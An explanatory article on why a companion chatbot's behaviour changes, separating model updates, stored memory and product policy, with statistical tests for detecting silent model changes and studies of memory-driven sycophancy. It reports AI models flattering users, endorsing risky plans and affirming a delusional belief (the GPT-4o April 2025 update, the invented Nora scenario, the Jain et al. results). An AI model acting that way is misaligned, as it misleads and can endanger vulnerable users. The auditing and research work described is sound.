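# Why a companion chatbot's behaviour changed: telling model updates, stored memory and product policy apart

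## What shapes a companion chatbot's reply

A companion chatbot is one that someone uses over months for company, support or romance. Replika is made for this purpose, while OpenAI's ChatGPT is a general assistant that many people use in the same way. Both run on a language model, a program that writes text one word at a time. Other software determines what text goes into the model and which of its replies reach the user. Providers change both the model and this software, sometimes without announcing it, and people who talk to the same chatbot every day notice.

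A user complains, "It used to argue with me, now it agrees with everything." The complaint fits the three usual explanations equally well. The provider may have replaced the model with a newer version that flatters more (a model update). The chatbot may have stored notes about the user, such as that she likes encouragement, and these may be influencing its replies (stored memory). Or the provider may have decided that the product should be gentler with people and changed its instructions or filters (product policy).

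One user's complaints may have more than one cause. *Understanding the Benefits and Challenges of Using Large Language Model-based Conversational Agents* (2023) describes what Replika users called "Post-update Blues": after an update, their chatbots spoke differently, lost memories and became emotionally unavailable, for anything from a few hours to a couple of months. Changed speech suggests a change in the model or its instructions, while lost memories suggest a problem with the memory system. Users' distress can be serious. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) reports on research that used Reddit posts to follow 30 disruptions of companion products and found immediate rises in anxiety, stress and suicide-related expression. These results describe whole communities and cannot show how any one user fared.

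### One message through the system

When a user types "I'm quitting my job tomorrow. Good idea, right?", software puts other text in front of the message before the model receives it.

Part of that text is the system prompt, the provider's hidden instructions. Anthropic places one at the start of every conversation in the web, desktop and phone apps for its chatbot Claude, and revises it periodically. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version of the core prompt for its current models and also uses unpublished ones.

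Another part is stored memory, the information the system has kept from the user's earlier conversations. The programmer Willison (2025), in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, wrote that after an upgrade in April 2025, ChatGPT kept a detailed summary of his past conversations and inserted it into every new chat. He found this out by accident when he asked for a picture of his dog in a pelican costume and it came back with a sign reading "Half Moon Bay", the town where he lives. The sign appeared because he had mentioned the town in earlier chats. The current version, which Thurrott's *OpenAI is Improving How ChatGPT’s Memory Works* (2026) dates to June 2026, compiles such memories in the background. OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that users can read and correct a summary of them.

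The current conversation comes last, with every message and reply so far and the new message at the end. OpenAI explains that ChatGPT takes earlier context into account because a request that looks ordinary on its own can mean something else after signs of distress. If the user wrote an hour ago that she had not slept for four days, a good reply to the question about her job would be different.

The provider may then send the message to a model other than the usual one, which is called routing. In September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that OpenAI was testing a system that moved sensitive and emotional messages to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for them (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The switch was temporary and applied to single messages. Users could find out which model was active by asking, but according to The Decoder, a technology news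 site, it was not obvious otherwise. One subscriber complained on OpenAI's forum, in *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, that a chat begun on the older model GPT-4o kept switching to a censored version of GPT-5 and stayed there. OpenAI's support staff attributed this to safety routing, but the subscriber suspected a bug.

Other routing systems are more visible. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes automated checks that can move a request to a less capable model, with a notice to the user and a label on the reply. The conversation then stays on that model until the user switches back. These checks concern topics such as cyberattacks and biology, so a companion user will rarely trigger them. Their design is still relevant to companion chatbots because they cover everything the model receives, including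 stored memory. Text the user did not type that day can therefore change which model replies.

The weights of whichever model gets the message produce the reply. Weights are numbers inside a language model that are set during training, and everyone who uses the same version shares them. The model uses the assembled text to compute a probability for each possible next word. The software then draws one word at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that the draw includes only the most likely words, those whose probabilities together reach a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999.

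The same system can therefore give different replies to the same message on the same day. Suppose the old version would have pushed back on a risky plan six times in ten. Three replies in a row would still all be agreeable by chance about 6% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064), and someone who chats every day has many chances to see this.

Finally, a filter may stop the reply. This is a separate program that blocks or replaces certain kinds of messages. It is often a classifier, which Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* describes as a smaller, automated AI system that detects certain requests or outputs. Filters can act on the user's message as well as the reply, and can trigger routing instead of a refusal. If a filter substitutes a stock sentence, that sentence appears under the companion's name even though the model did not generate it.

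### A formula for the reply

The whole path fits in one line:

reply = f(weights, provider's instructions and filters, stored memory, conversation, chance)

Here f is the machinery that combines the inputs. The second input covers the system prompt, the filters, the routing rules and settings such as how long a model reasons before it answers. The inputs differ in who can change them and how far a change reaches.

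| Input | Who can change it | Whom a change reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The provider, by retraining or by swapping versions; the user, only where the product offers a choice of models | Everyone on that version |
| Instructions and filters | The provider; users can adjust a few settings, such as tone | Everyone, or the groups of users that the provider selects |
| Stored memory | The user, by talking, editing or deleting; the provider, by redesigning the memory system | One user, or everyone after a redesign |
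| Conversation | The user, and the chatbot's own earlier replies | One conversation |
| Chance | Nobody, though the provider sets how much of it there is | One reply |

An input to the chatbot's reply can change while everything the user sees stays the same. When OpenAI retired its GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations continued automatically on newer models, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. A user who opened an old conversation the next day saw the same history, but the next reply came from a newer model.

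The system that serves the model can also break. In August 2025 a fault sent some requests for one of Anthropic's models to servers configured for another purpose. It affected 0.8% of requests to that model at first and 16% in the worst hour. Routing was "sticky", so a user whose request had gone to a wrong server was likely to be sent there again. Many other users noticed nothing, so Anthropic received contradictory reports. The three usual explanations (model updates, stored memory and product policy) don't cover a fault of this kind, so any attempt to identify the cause of a change also has to allow for one.

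### What it means for a component to have caused the change

A component caused the change if restoring its earlier state, with all else held fixed, would restore the earlier behaviour. "Behaviour" has to mean the whole spread of replies that a given message would get over many draws, since a single reply depends partly on luck. Write B for that spread, W for the weights, P for the provider's instructions and filters, and M for stored memory, with 0 for the time before the change and 1 for the time after. The user has noticed that B(W₁, P₁, M₁) differs from B(W₀, P₀, M₀). The weights caused this if

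B(W₀, P₁, M₁) ≈ B(W₀, P₀, M₀)

that is, if the old weights bring back the old behaviour even under the new instructions and the new memory. The same test applies to P and to M.

Suppose a chatbot used to disagree with a risky plan in 60% of sampled replies and now does so in 10%. If restoring only the old weights brings the figure back to 58%, the change in weights caused the drop. If the figure stayed at 10%, one would look for the cause elsewhere. A figure of 35% would be hard to interpret, and when several components changed at once, this definition of a cause can give two causes or none.

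The conversation has to be the same on both sides of the comparison, which in practice means starting a new one. Earlier replies in a thread are part of the chatbot's input, so twenty flattering replies may make the next one more flattering even after the component that started the flattery has been restored.

In the spring of 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes, none of them to the model's weights: a lower default for how hard the model reasons, a bug that kept discarding its earlier reasoning, and a line in the system prompt that capped the length of replies. Developers who used the models directly, outside Claude Code, were not affected. Engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure what each contributed. One evaluation showed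 a 3% drop in performance, so they removed the length limit. The bug had made Claude seem forgetful, and users of a companion chatbot could easily mistake the effects of a similar bug for those of a new model.

Grok, the chatbot that answers posts on the social network X, offers a case closer to the complaint about agreement. After it produced hateful posts in July 2025, a statement from its account, reproduced in Willison (2025), described experiments that removed instructions in the same way. The experiments identified several lines as responsible, including one that told the model to understand the "tone, context and language" of a post and reflect them in its answer. According to the statement, these lines made Grok reinforce whatever leanings a user had already shown. If this is right, a sentence or two of instruction can make a chatbot agree with everything. The statement comes from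 the provider and includes no measurements.

### Which component changed, and why the provider changed it

A provider may change a model's weights to carry out a policy, so "the model" and "the policy" can both be correct explanations of the same change in behaviour. People who argue over which is to blame are often answering different questions, one about which component changed and the other about why the provider changed it.

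OpenAI used two different components to handle users in distress within a few weeks. In September 2025, it routed messages that showed signs of acute distress to its reasoning models. On 3 October, it retrained GPT-5 Instant, the faster model, to handle such messages itself, and then began routing them there instead. *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the retraining reduced undesirable responses by 65 to 80%, on OpenAI's own measure. A user who found her companion more careful in September may have been talking to a different model for a few messages. If she noticed the change in late October, the likelier cause was new weights in the default model. The policy was the same throughout. Using both methods was deliberate, since OpenAI describes its general approach to such conversations as a combination of further training and changes to the product.

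A company can also change a chatbot's instructions while leaving the model as it is. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts that, after an April 2025 update made GPT-4o too flattering, the company changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night and began restoring the earlier version of the model on Monday. In between, users were still talking to the faulty model, but with corrected instructions.

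A change of tone can come from either the system prompt or the model's weights. On 22 January 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, in an update whose heading names the system prompt. On 10 February it made the same model "more measured and grounded in tone", this time for outside developers as well as in ChatGPT, which suggests a change to the weights. Someone chatting every evening would have seen both simply as changes of tone, less than three weeks apart.

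Sometimes the reason for a change has little to do with its effect. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it. The company had meant to improve the length of replies, but its monitoring detected an increase in content flags. Knowing the company's aim would not have explained that increase.

### Chatting does not retrain the model

Ordinary conversation does not change a chatbot's weights. Every user of a given version gets the same weights, which stay fixed until the provider replaces them. Many users assume that a chatbot learns from them as they talk, and that they must have taught it any change in its character. Willison calls this a common misconception. The chatbot appears to learn because the conversation grows longer or the stored memory fills up.

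Users can also influence a model's weights more slowly, because a provider may later train on their conversations or ratings. In the kind of training OpenAI describes, the model writes answers to prompts, reward signals score them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. For the April 2025 update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it concedes that such ratings can favour agreeable answers. A user's approval may therefore help make a later version more flattering, but it is combined with other users' ratings, and the change affects everyone who uses that version.

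A model with fixed weights does not adjust itself after an update, although one Replika user explained the blues that followed an update as "the AI figuring out how to handle the new data sets". Still, many users found that rating messages up or down, or repeating old conversations, brought back some of the former character until the next major update reset it. One would expect this pattern if the ratings fed something that Replika kept for each user, and the update replaced the shared model.

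### What the answer is good for

Each cause has its own remedy, and the wrong remedy can do harm. For example, if a new snapshot (one fixed, dated version of the model's weights) has made the chatbot flattering, deleting its memories will not fix that. It will erase months of context, which may be much of what made the companion feel like the user's own.

A rollback returns a product to an earlier snapshot. It restores the old weights but leaves stored memories in place. Those memories may include notes the system compiled from conversations with the bad snapshot, in which the chatbot praised a plan or endorsed a suspicion. OpenAI says memory made sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect. For a user with such notes, the repair is incomplete until she has also reviewed what the system has stored about her.

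Neither step affects a policy that the provider applies through the system prompt or a filter. If such a policy caused the change, the user can try the available settings, such as ChatGPT's menu for style and tone. If those don't help, only the provider can restore the earlier behaviour.

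## How model updates reach users and how they are detected

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the next year. Anyone who used it daily that year talked to several different models under the same name. In May 2025, after withdrawing one such update, OpenAI explained how it makes and releases them.

### How a provider makes an update

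An update starts from a base model, which has learned to continue text from a very large body of writing. Engineers first train this model on a broad set of ideal answers, written by people or by existing models, in a step called supervised fine-tuning. They then train it further with reinforcement learning, using reward signals. OpenAI combines many signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the company's Model Spec (its published description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it.

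The balance between the signals shapes the model's character. OpenAI gives no formula, but the simplest way to combine the signals is a weighted sum:

R = a₁r₁ + a₂r₂ + …

Each r is the score from one signal, and each a is the weight the provider gives that signal. Suppose a user announces that she is quitting her job, and the model writes a candid answer and a flattering one. A helpfulness signal scores the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5, while a user-approval signal scores them 0.3 and 0.9. The candid answer scores higher overall if helpfulness has 80% of the weight, 0.70 against 0.58, but the flattering answer scores higher if the weights are equal, 0.70 against 0.55. Training with equal weights would then make flattery more likely, even though nobody at the company had asked for it.

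Engineers test many small adjustments to the training separately and then combine them in one model. Adjustments that looked harmless in separate tests can cause problems once combined, and OpenAI suspects this happened in April 2025.

### Trials and gradual release

Before release, staff run offline evaluations, which test the candidate model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Experienced staff also talk to the model to assess its manner, and safety evaluations can block the launch. The company then runs an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the candidate while everyone else stays on the old model. It compares the two groups' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers shown side by side, and how much they use the product. These measures reflect what users like or do, so a flattering model could score well on them.

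A release also takes time. OpenAI began rolling out the April 2025 update on a Thursday and finished on the Friday, and the later rollback took about 24 hours. During both periods, two users could send ChatGPT the same message and get replies from different snapshots. This could also happen during the A/B test, before the official release. If the company drops a candidate after a trial, the users who had it may see their chatbot change and then change back, with no recorded release to explain it.

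A friend's chatbot seeming unchanged is therefore weak evidence against an update, as is the lack of an announcement. OpenAI did not announce the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It has since promised to announce even subtle updates and to describe their known limitations.

Many companion apps run on a model that another company supplies. Their developers reach it through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send text to another and receive a reply. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), suppliers change weights, safety policies and the systems that run the model without changing the address developers use, which can make the model refuse requests it used to accept. The app's maker could therefore truthfully say that it had changed nothing. Published safety tests may not help either, because they may describe a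 different model from the one now in service, a problem *Silent Updates* (2026) raises.

### The traces an update leaves

An update should change replies from one day to the next rather than gradually over weeks. Many users should notice the change at about the same time, since they share the model's weights. It should also affect many subjects, because fine-tuning usually alters all of a model's weights and training in one field can change answers in others (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*). It should appear even in accounts with no stored memory, including new ones.

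The last trace is the most useful because it suggests that stored memory is not the only cause. It does not rule out a new system prompt, which can also reach everyone overnight. Gradual release makes the shift harder to date, and reports from people who read each other's complaints online are not independent.

The shift may also be uneven. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning two models on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful from none to all. The models changed mainly in particular dimensions of behaviour, and a single overall score would have missed this. A companion chatbot could likewise become much more agreeable about risky plans while its recipes and film recommendations stayed the same.

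### Comparing replies from two dates

One can test for an update by sending a fixed list of messages, called a probe set, many times each in new conversations, and then doing the same some weeks later. The two sets of replies will always differ somewhat, so a difference suggests an update only if it is larger than chance would explain.

Suppose the probes describe risky plans, and a judge marks each reply that endorses a plan likely to hurt the user. The judge finds such harmful agreement in 60 of 200 replies before the suspected update and 90 of 200 after it. The usual test for two proportions is

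z = (p₂ − p₁) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of replies, and p is the rate in both collections together. Here p₁ is 0.30, p₂ is 0.45 and p is 0.375. The bottom of the fraction comes to about 0.048, so z is about 3.1. If nothing had changed, a gap this large in either direction would turn up about twice in a thousand comparisons. Statisticians call that probability the p-value and commonly treat anything below 5% as evidence of a difference.

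With a tenth of the replies, the rates are the same (6 of 20 before and 9 of 20 after), but z is only about 1.0. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in three. Most users who compare their chatbot before and after have a sample this small or smaller.

However, the small sample is compatible with anything from a fall of about 15 percentage points to a rise of about 45, so it does not show that the chatbot stayed the same. When *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* finds no change, it also reports how large a change could have gone undetected. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 45% would require about 160 replies from each date.

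A gradual release makes detection harder. If users pool their replies when only half the users have the new snapshot, the expected rate after the update is 37.5% instead of 45%. With 200 replies from each date, z drops to about 1.6, so a real change could be mistaken for chance.

Someone who runs the test every day at the 5% threshold will get about 18 false alarms a year from a chatbot that never changes. The Bonferroni correction reduces false alarms by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) uses it when comparing many features of the same texts. Human and AI judges also make mistakes, so two runs on an unchanged chatbot can produce different counts.

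### Early comparisons of ChatGPT

In 2023 a Reddit user asked whether anyone else had noticed GPT-4 getting "dumber", and the post drew wide attention. That year Chen, Zaharia and Zou published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which compared two releases each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, several months apart. According to Dima and colleagues' summary, performance improved on some tasks and worsened on others. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) mentions shifts in accuracy, formatting and safety behaviour.

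Chauvin and colleagues object that this method takes thousands of queries and that it compared explicitly different versions. Showing that two known releases differ, as the study did, is easier than catching an unannounced change. The study still supports the users' basic complaint, since the model changed while the product name people saw stayed the same.

Running such tests continuously is expensive. A project called DailyBench tested five models on a standard set of questions four times a day, and its developer stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Researchers later looked for tests that could detect a change without measuring how good the answers were.

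### Comparing the features of many texts

Dima and colleagues had models write thousands of invented reviews, news stories and tweets. They measured simple features of each text, such as its word count, its emotional tone and the variety of its vocabulary, and compared the features with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For word count, the test takes every possible length x and finds the share of texts no longer than x in each collection, F₁(x) and F₂(x). The test statistic is the largest gap between the two:

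D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

A large D means that the lengths probably came from different distributions. The method needs only the text of the replies, but a lot of it. To measure its power, the researchers mixed the output of two successive OpenAI models in varying proportions. With 11,000 texts in each collection, word count alone was enough to tell the two collections apart in 97% of the pairs whose mixtures differed by three percentage points, but in none that differed by two. With 22,000 texts, it was enough in 84% of the pairs that differed by two points. The test could therefore detect a release that had reached only a few percent of replies, at least when the old and new models differ as much as those two.

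The test can also detect changes in the system prompt, so it can pick up a policy change as well as a model update. The researchers added a line telling a model to ignore the statement that it was "the darkest and saddest LLM ever", and had it write 3,000 book reviews. The reviews looked normal to a reader, but their average sentiment score fell from 0.58 to 0.42, which the test detected easily. A version with "brightest and happiest" also lowered the score, to 0.48, so the direction of the shift is a poor guide to the content of the new instruction.

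### Comparing a service with a copy of its model

Some companies publish their models' weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. For these open-weight models, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares the online service with a local copy known to be authentic.

The method uses 100 ordinary user messages, with one reply to each from the service and 100 from the local copy. Every reply gets a score for how unexpected its words are according to the copy's predictions. If the service's reply scores higher than 73 of the 100 local ones, its percentile is 0.73. The percentiles for the 100 messages spread evenly between 0 and 1 when the two models are the same, but tend to bunch when they differ. A standard test (Cramér–von Mises) measures how far the percentiles depart from an even spread.

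The researchers simulated providers that secretly sent anywhere from none to all of their requests to an altered model. They averaged the test's detection rate over that whole range, so a perfect test would score close to 1. The average was 0.86 to 0.90 for hidden prompts meant to disable a model's safety training, and 0.39 to 0.64 for models whose weights were compressed to 4 bits each to save money. The test mostly missed milder compression, to 8 bits, with an average of 0.05 to 0.13. It also detected fine-tuning on 500 examples within the first pass through them.

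The messages look like normal traffic, so a dishonest provider would find it hard to recognise the test and answer it with the genuine model. But testers cannot use the method on ChatGPT's main models, because OpenAI keeps their weights private. To test a companion app built on an open-weight model, they would need to know which model it uses and how the developer configured it.

### Tracking the probabilities behind a word

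Some APIs return the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely next tokens (words or parts of words) along with the reply. These numbers give much more information about the model than the chosen token does. If the probability of "yes" drops from 60% to 55%, someone who sees only the replies would need hundreds of them to notice, while the probabilities show the change almost at once.

They do fluctuate a little, because the computation depends on which other requests the server is handling and on which processor does the work. Chauvin and colleagues therefore average over repeated requests. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and do this ten times on each occasion. For each of the n tokens that appear, they compute the average log probability on the first occasion, A, and on the second, B. The test statistic is the average gap:

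S = (1/n) Σ |Aᵢ − Bᵢ|

To test whether S is larger than chance would produce, they repeatedly shuffle the twenty responses, split them into two new groups of ten and recompute S. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which S is at least as large as the original value.

The researchers tried this on 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models. They scored each method by the chance that an altered model would get a higher test statistic than an unaltered one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Their method averaged 0.915, against 0.878 for a set of algebra questions and 0.670 for an earlier test that compares the text of replies. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning, in which training adjusts the weights once using one example. LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that takes less compute and changes the weights much less, was hard for every method to detect.

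They then checked 189 live services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, none of them in the 19 OpenAI services on the list. They flagged a change only when S was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, a cautious threshold that suits such frequent testing. They report contacting four providers. Two did not reply and two would not share details, so no provider confirmed a change.

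Only 23% of the services reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the probabilities. A provider can also unintentionally interfere with detection. Within one hour on 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which blocked one-token requests.

### Prompts on the border between two answers

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, get similar sensitivity from the text of replies alone. Their method, B3IT, relies on a setting called temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of words. The model gives each token i a score zᵢ, and the software turns the scores into probabilities at temperature T:

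P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

If the two leading tokens have scores of 2.00 and 1.99 and the rest are far behind, the model picks them about 50.2% and 49.8% of the time at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.001, it picks the first in more than 99.99% of replies. A tiny change in the weights that reversed the two scores would go unnoticed at the higher temperature but would change the token picked in nearly every reply at the lower one.

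The researchers therefore look for "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are practically tied as the most likely next token. They send many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep those that produce more than one answer. In theory, exact ties should almost never occur, but rounding and small fluctuations in the computation make them common enough to find. The researchers then record 50 answers to each of five border inputs and later request three more answers to each. If a small change to the model has broken the ties, each prompt now gives the same answer every time.

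Three answers to one prompt would be too few, because even if two possible answers were equally likely, all three would agree by chance a quarter of the time. The chance of this happening on all five prompts is about one in a thousand (0.25⁵).

On altered versions of nine open-weight models, B3IT scored 0.9 on the same scale, which runs from guessing to perfect detection, and 0.87 when the alteration was a single step of fine-tuning. The best of the other text-only tests scored 0.61 at the same cost. The researchers found border inputs on about three quarters of 131 commercial services. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. The change in one of the eight matched the public change log of the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for one model to an entirely different one. This is better confirmation than the earlier monitoring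 obtained, though it covers a single case.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a test that uses questions anyone could type. Each question asks a model to pick from a short list of options, such as letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in which options they pick most often, so their choices over 50 repetitions of five such questions work as a fingerprint. The researchers tried the test on 16 recent models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5, passing each one off as each of the others. For the four models they examined most closely, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time.

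The methods differ greatly in what they require. The price below for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is an estimate for 22,000 texts from either of the two models in the mixing experiment. It is based on a rate of $12 per million output tokens, which Chauvin and colleagues use for their own comparisons.

| Test | Access needed | Size of one test | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on text features | Text of replies | 3,000 to 22,000 texts per date | About $28 to $75 per date for 22,000 texts |
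| Rank-based uniformity test | Text of replies and a local copy of the model | 100 replies from the service, 10,000 from the copy | 100 short replies, plus hardware to run the copy |
| Log-probability tracking | Token probabilities | 20 replies of one token | $0.14 a year for hourly tests |
| B3IT | Text of replies at temperature zero | 15 replies of one token, after a one-time search | $2.20 a year for hourly tests |
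| Multiple-choice fingerprint | Text of replies from the service and from a trusted source | 250 short replies | $0.003 to $0.048 per test |

### Using these tests on a companion app

Researchers built all these tests for APIs, where the tester controls nearly everything that goes into the model. In a companion app, the system prompt, stored memory and filters also affect the reply, and the user usually cannot set the temperature or see probabilities. Such a user is left with two tests: the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which needs thousands of texts, and the multiple-choice fingerprint, which a patient person could do by hand in 250 new conversations on each date.

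Stored memory would still spoil the comparison, because an account in daily use holds different memories in June than in May, and its replies may differ even if the provider has changed nothing. The tester would have to use an account with memory switched off on both dates. Even then, a new system prompt could produce a positive result. Miao and colleagues found that, for some models, minor configuration changes triggered their test even though the model stayed the same. Separating these causes requires experiments that vary memory and model together.

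Someone who tests only the API can miss changes to the app. Chauvin and colleagues saw no change between June and December 2025 in a dated version of GPT-4o that OpenAI offers to developers. But OpenAI retrained ChatGPT's default model that October, so many ChatGPT users were getting replies from new weights while the dated version appeared stable.

A positive result also does not mean that the chatbot has become worse. A single step of fine-tuning, for example, may make no difference that a user could notice. Zhu and colleagues found that one commercial service left out the blank space at the start of each reply. A rival test that compares replies character by character reported a difference in every trial of that service, but in only 21% of trials once they put the space back.

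Finding out whether a companion chatbot has become more harmful requires scoring its replies for harm, as in the example of the 200 replies. The cheap tests can still show when that is worth doing. Chauvin and colleagues recommend running theirs continuously and investigating more closely when it detects a change.

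## How stored memory changes a chatbot's behaviour

Stored memory can change how a companion chatbot behaves with one user while its behaviour with everyone else stays the same. As notes about her accumulate, the chatbot's behaviour can change gradually over months in which the provider changes nothing.

### From conversation to note and back

Suppose a user writes in October, "My sister and I aren't speaking, so I'm dreading Christmas." A language model reads the conversation and extracts short statements about her, such as "User is estranged from her sister." According to *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT does this during the conversation, while Claude does it at the end of a session. The system stores the statement in a list, a running summary or a network of linked facts. When she starts a new conversation, the system retrieves some or all of what it has stored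 and inserts it before her message, usually in the system prompt.

The simplest design retrieves everything. Pulipaka and colleagues write it as

p = [M ‖ q]

where M is the full set of notes about the user, q is her new message, ‖ means that one text follows the other, and p is what the model receives. If she asks in December for help with a guest list, the model also gets the October note and may suggest leaving her sister out. The sisters may have made up by then. A more selective system compares the new message with each note and retrieves only the notes that are close to it in meaning.

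### ChatGPT's memory from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT with a small share of users in February 2024. Its *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) explains that users could ask ChatGPT to remember something or let it pick up details itself. A parent who had mentioned that her toddler loved jellyfish might later get a birthday card with a jellyfish in a party hat. These "saved memories" stay until the user deletes them, and deleting the conversation they came from does not remove them.

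In April 2025 OpenAI added "chat history", at first only for paying users, which draws on all of a user's past conversations. This feature put the town sign in Willison's dog picture. An investigation by Johann Rehberger, which Willison cites, suggested that the feature uses one summary for every topic. Willison had assumed a more complex design, in which ChatGPT searched old conversations for relevant passages.

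Willison got ChatGPT to print his summary by asking for the text under four headings. One covered how he likes ChatGPT to respond, another the topics of his past conversations, and a third facts about him, including his fondness for pelicans. The fourth held usage data, such as the age of his account and the share of his conversations that went to each model. It also included ratings of his last 121 messages, with 30 marked as "good interaction quality" and nine as "bad". Since the model produced this text, it may not match the stored summary exactly.

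For a companion chatbot, the entries on how to respond probably matter most. Willison's entries described him as someone who enjoys a playful tone but "always expects practical and actionable content underneath". A companion user's entries might say that she likes warm, affirming replies and dislikes being challenged. The model would receive that description before every conversation, including one about quitting her job.

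Willison also felt that he had lost control. He had been able to browse the saved memories and delete the unhelpful ones, but ChatGPT compiled and revised the summary on its own. He once asked a model to work out where he had taken a photograph, then had to repeat the experiment because he realised that it could get the town he was in from his earlier chats.

With the June 2026 version, OpenAI tried to fix memories that were outdated or wrong. Thurrott mentions saved memories that contradicted one another. The background process that OpenAI calls "dreaming" already existed in 2025, but only as a supplement to saved memories. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*, OpenAI concedes that it was never sufficient on its own. Dreaming now also revises old memories. Android Authority's *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything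 about you* (2026) gives the company's example, in which "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. What ChatGPT stores about a user can now change between two conversations even if she has said nothing new.

In OpenAI's internal tests, reported in Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory*, factual recall rose from 67.9% in the 2025 system to 82.8% in the 2026 system. The score for following users' preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%. If a user has a stored preference for agreement, a system that follows preferences more closely could flatter her more, which would raise its preference score.

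Companion apps may work differently. Their developers can build a memory system or buy one as a service. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) describes three such services. Mem0 keeps short notes in plain text, Zep stores a network of linked facts, and MemOS adds details such as the period a memory applies to. Replika users have reported lost memories, which suggests that the app also stores something about each user, but their reports do not show how its memory works.

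### How a belief might grow through memory

Nora, an invented user, has slept badly for a week. One night she writes that she has a special mission to warn her town about its water. The chatbot answers that this sounds frightening, that it knows of no problem with the water, and that she should talk to someone she trusts. The memory system stores "User feels she has a special mission to warn her town" but leaves out the chatbot's doubts.

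A week later, Nora asks whether to speak at a council meeting. The model receives the note along with her question and replies that the meeting could be an important step in her mission. Relieved, she writes at length about her plans, and the system stores "User has a mission to protect her town's water and is preparing to speak publicly." This second note states as fact what the first recorded as a feeling. The following week she asks whether to leave her job, and the model receives both notes with her question.

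Whether such notes multiply or die out depends on how many new ones each existing note leads to. A rough estimate is

R = n × a × s

where n is the number of conversations for which a note stays in memory, a is the chance that it leads the model to affirm the belief in any one of them, and s is the chance that the system stores the affirmation. If a note lasts for 40 conversations, produces an affirmation in 10% of them, and the system stores half of those, R is 2 and the notes multiply. If the system drops notes after ten conversations, R is 0.5, and they die out unless Nora keeps raising the subject.

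This feedback loop is a hypothesis, and the numbers are invented. The three experiments below each test one or two steps of it, but none follows a user's memory through repeated rounds.

### Advice with and without a memory profile

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested whether knowing about a user makes models more agreeable. For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges sent their everyday questions to a chatbot running on GPT 4.1 Mini, an average of 90 questions each. A language model then condensed each student's conversations into a memory profile.

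The researchers then gave five models ten short accounts of personal conflicts, each ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?" The accounts came from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers to judge their behaviour, and the researchers used only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each model answered under three conditions: with no background, with a student's actual conversations, and with a student's memory profile. A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not at least suggest that the user had done something wrong. GPT-4o judged the replies and agreed with the majority of three human judges 81.5% of the time.

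| Model | Sycophantic replies with no background | Change with the student's conversations | Change with the memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

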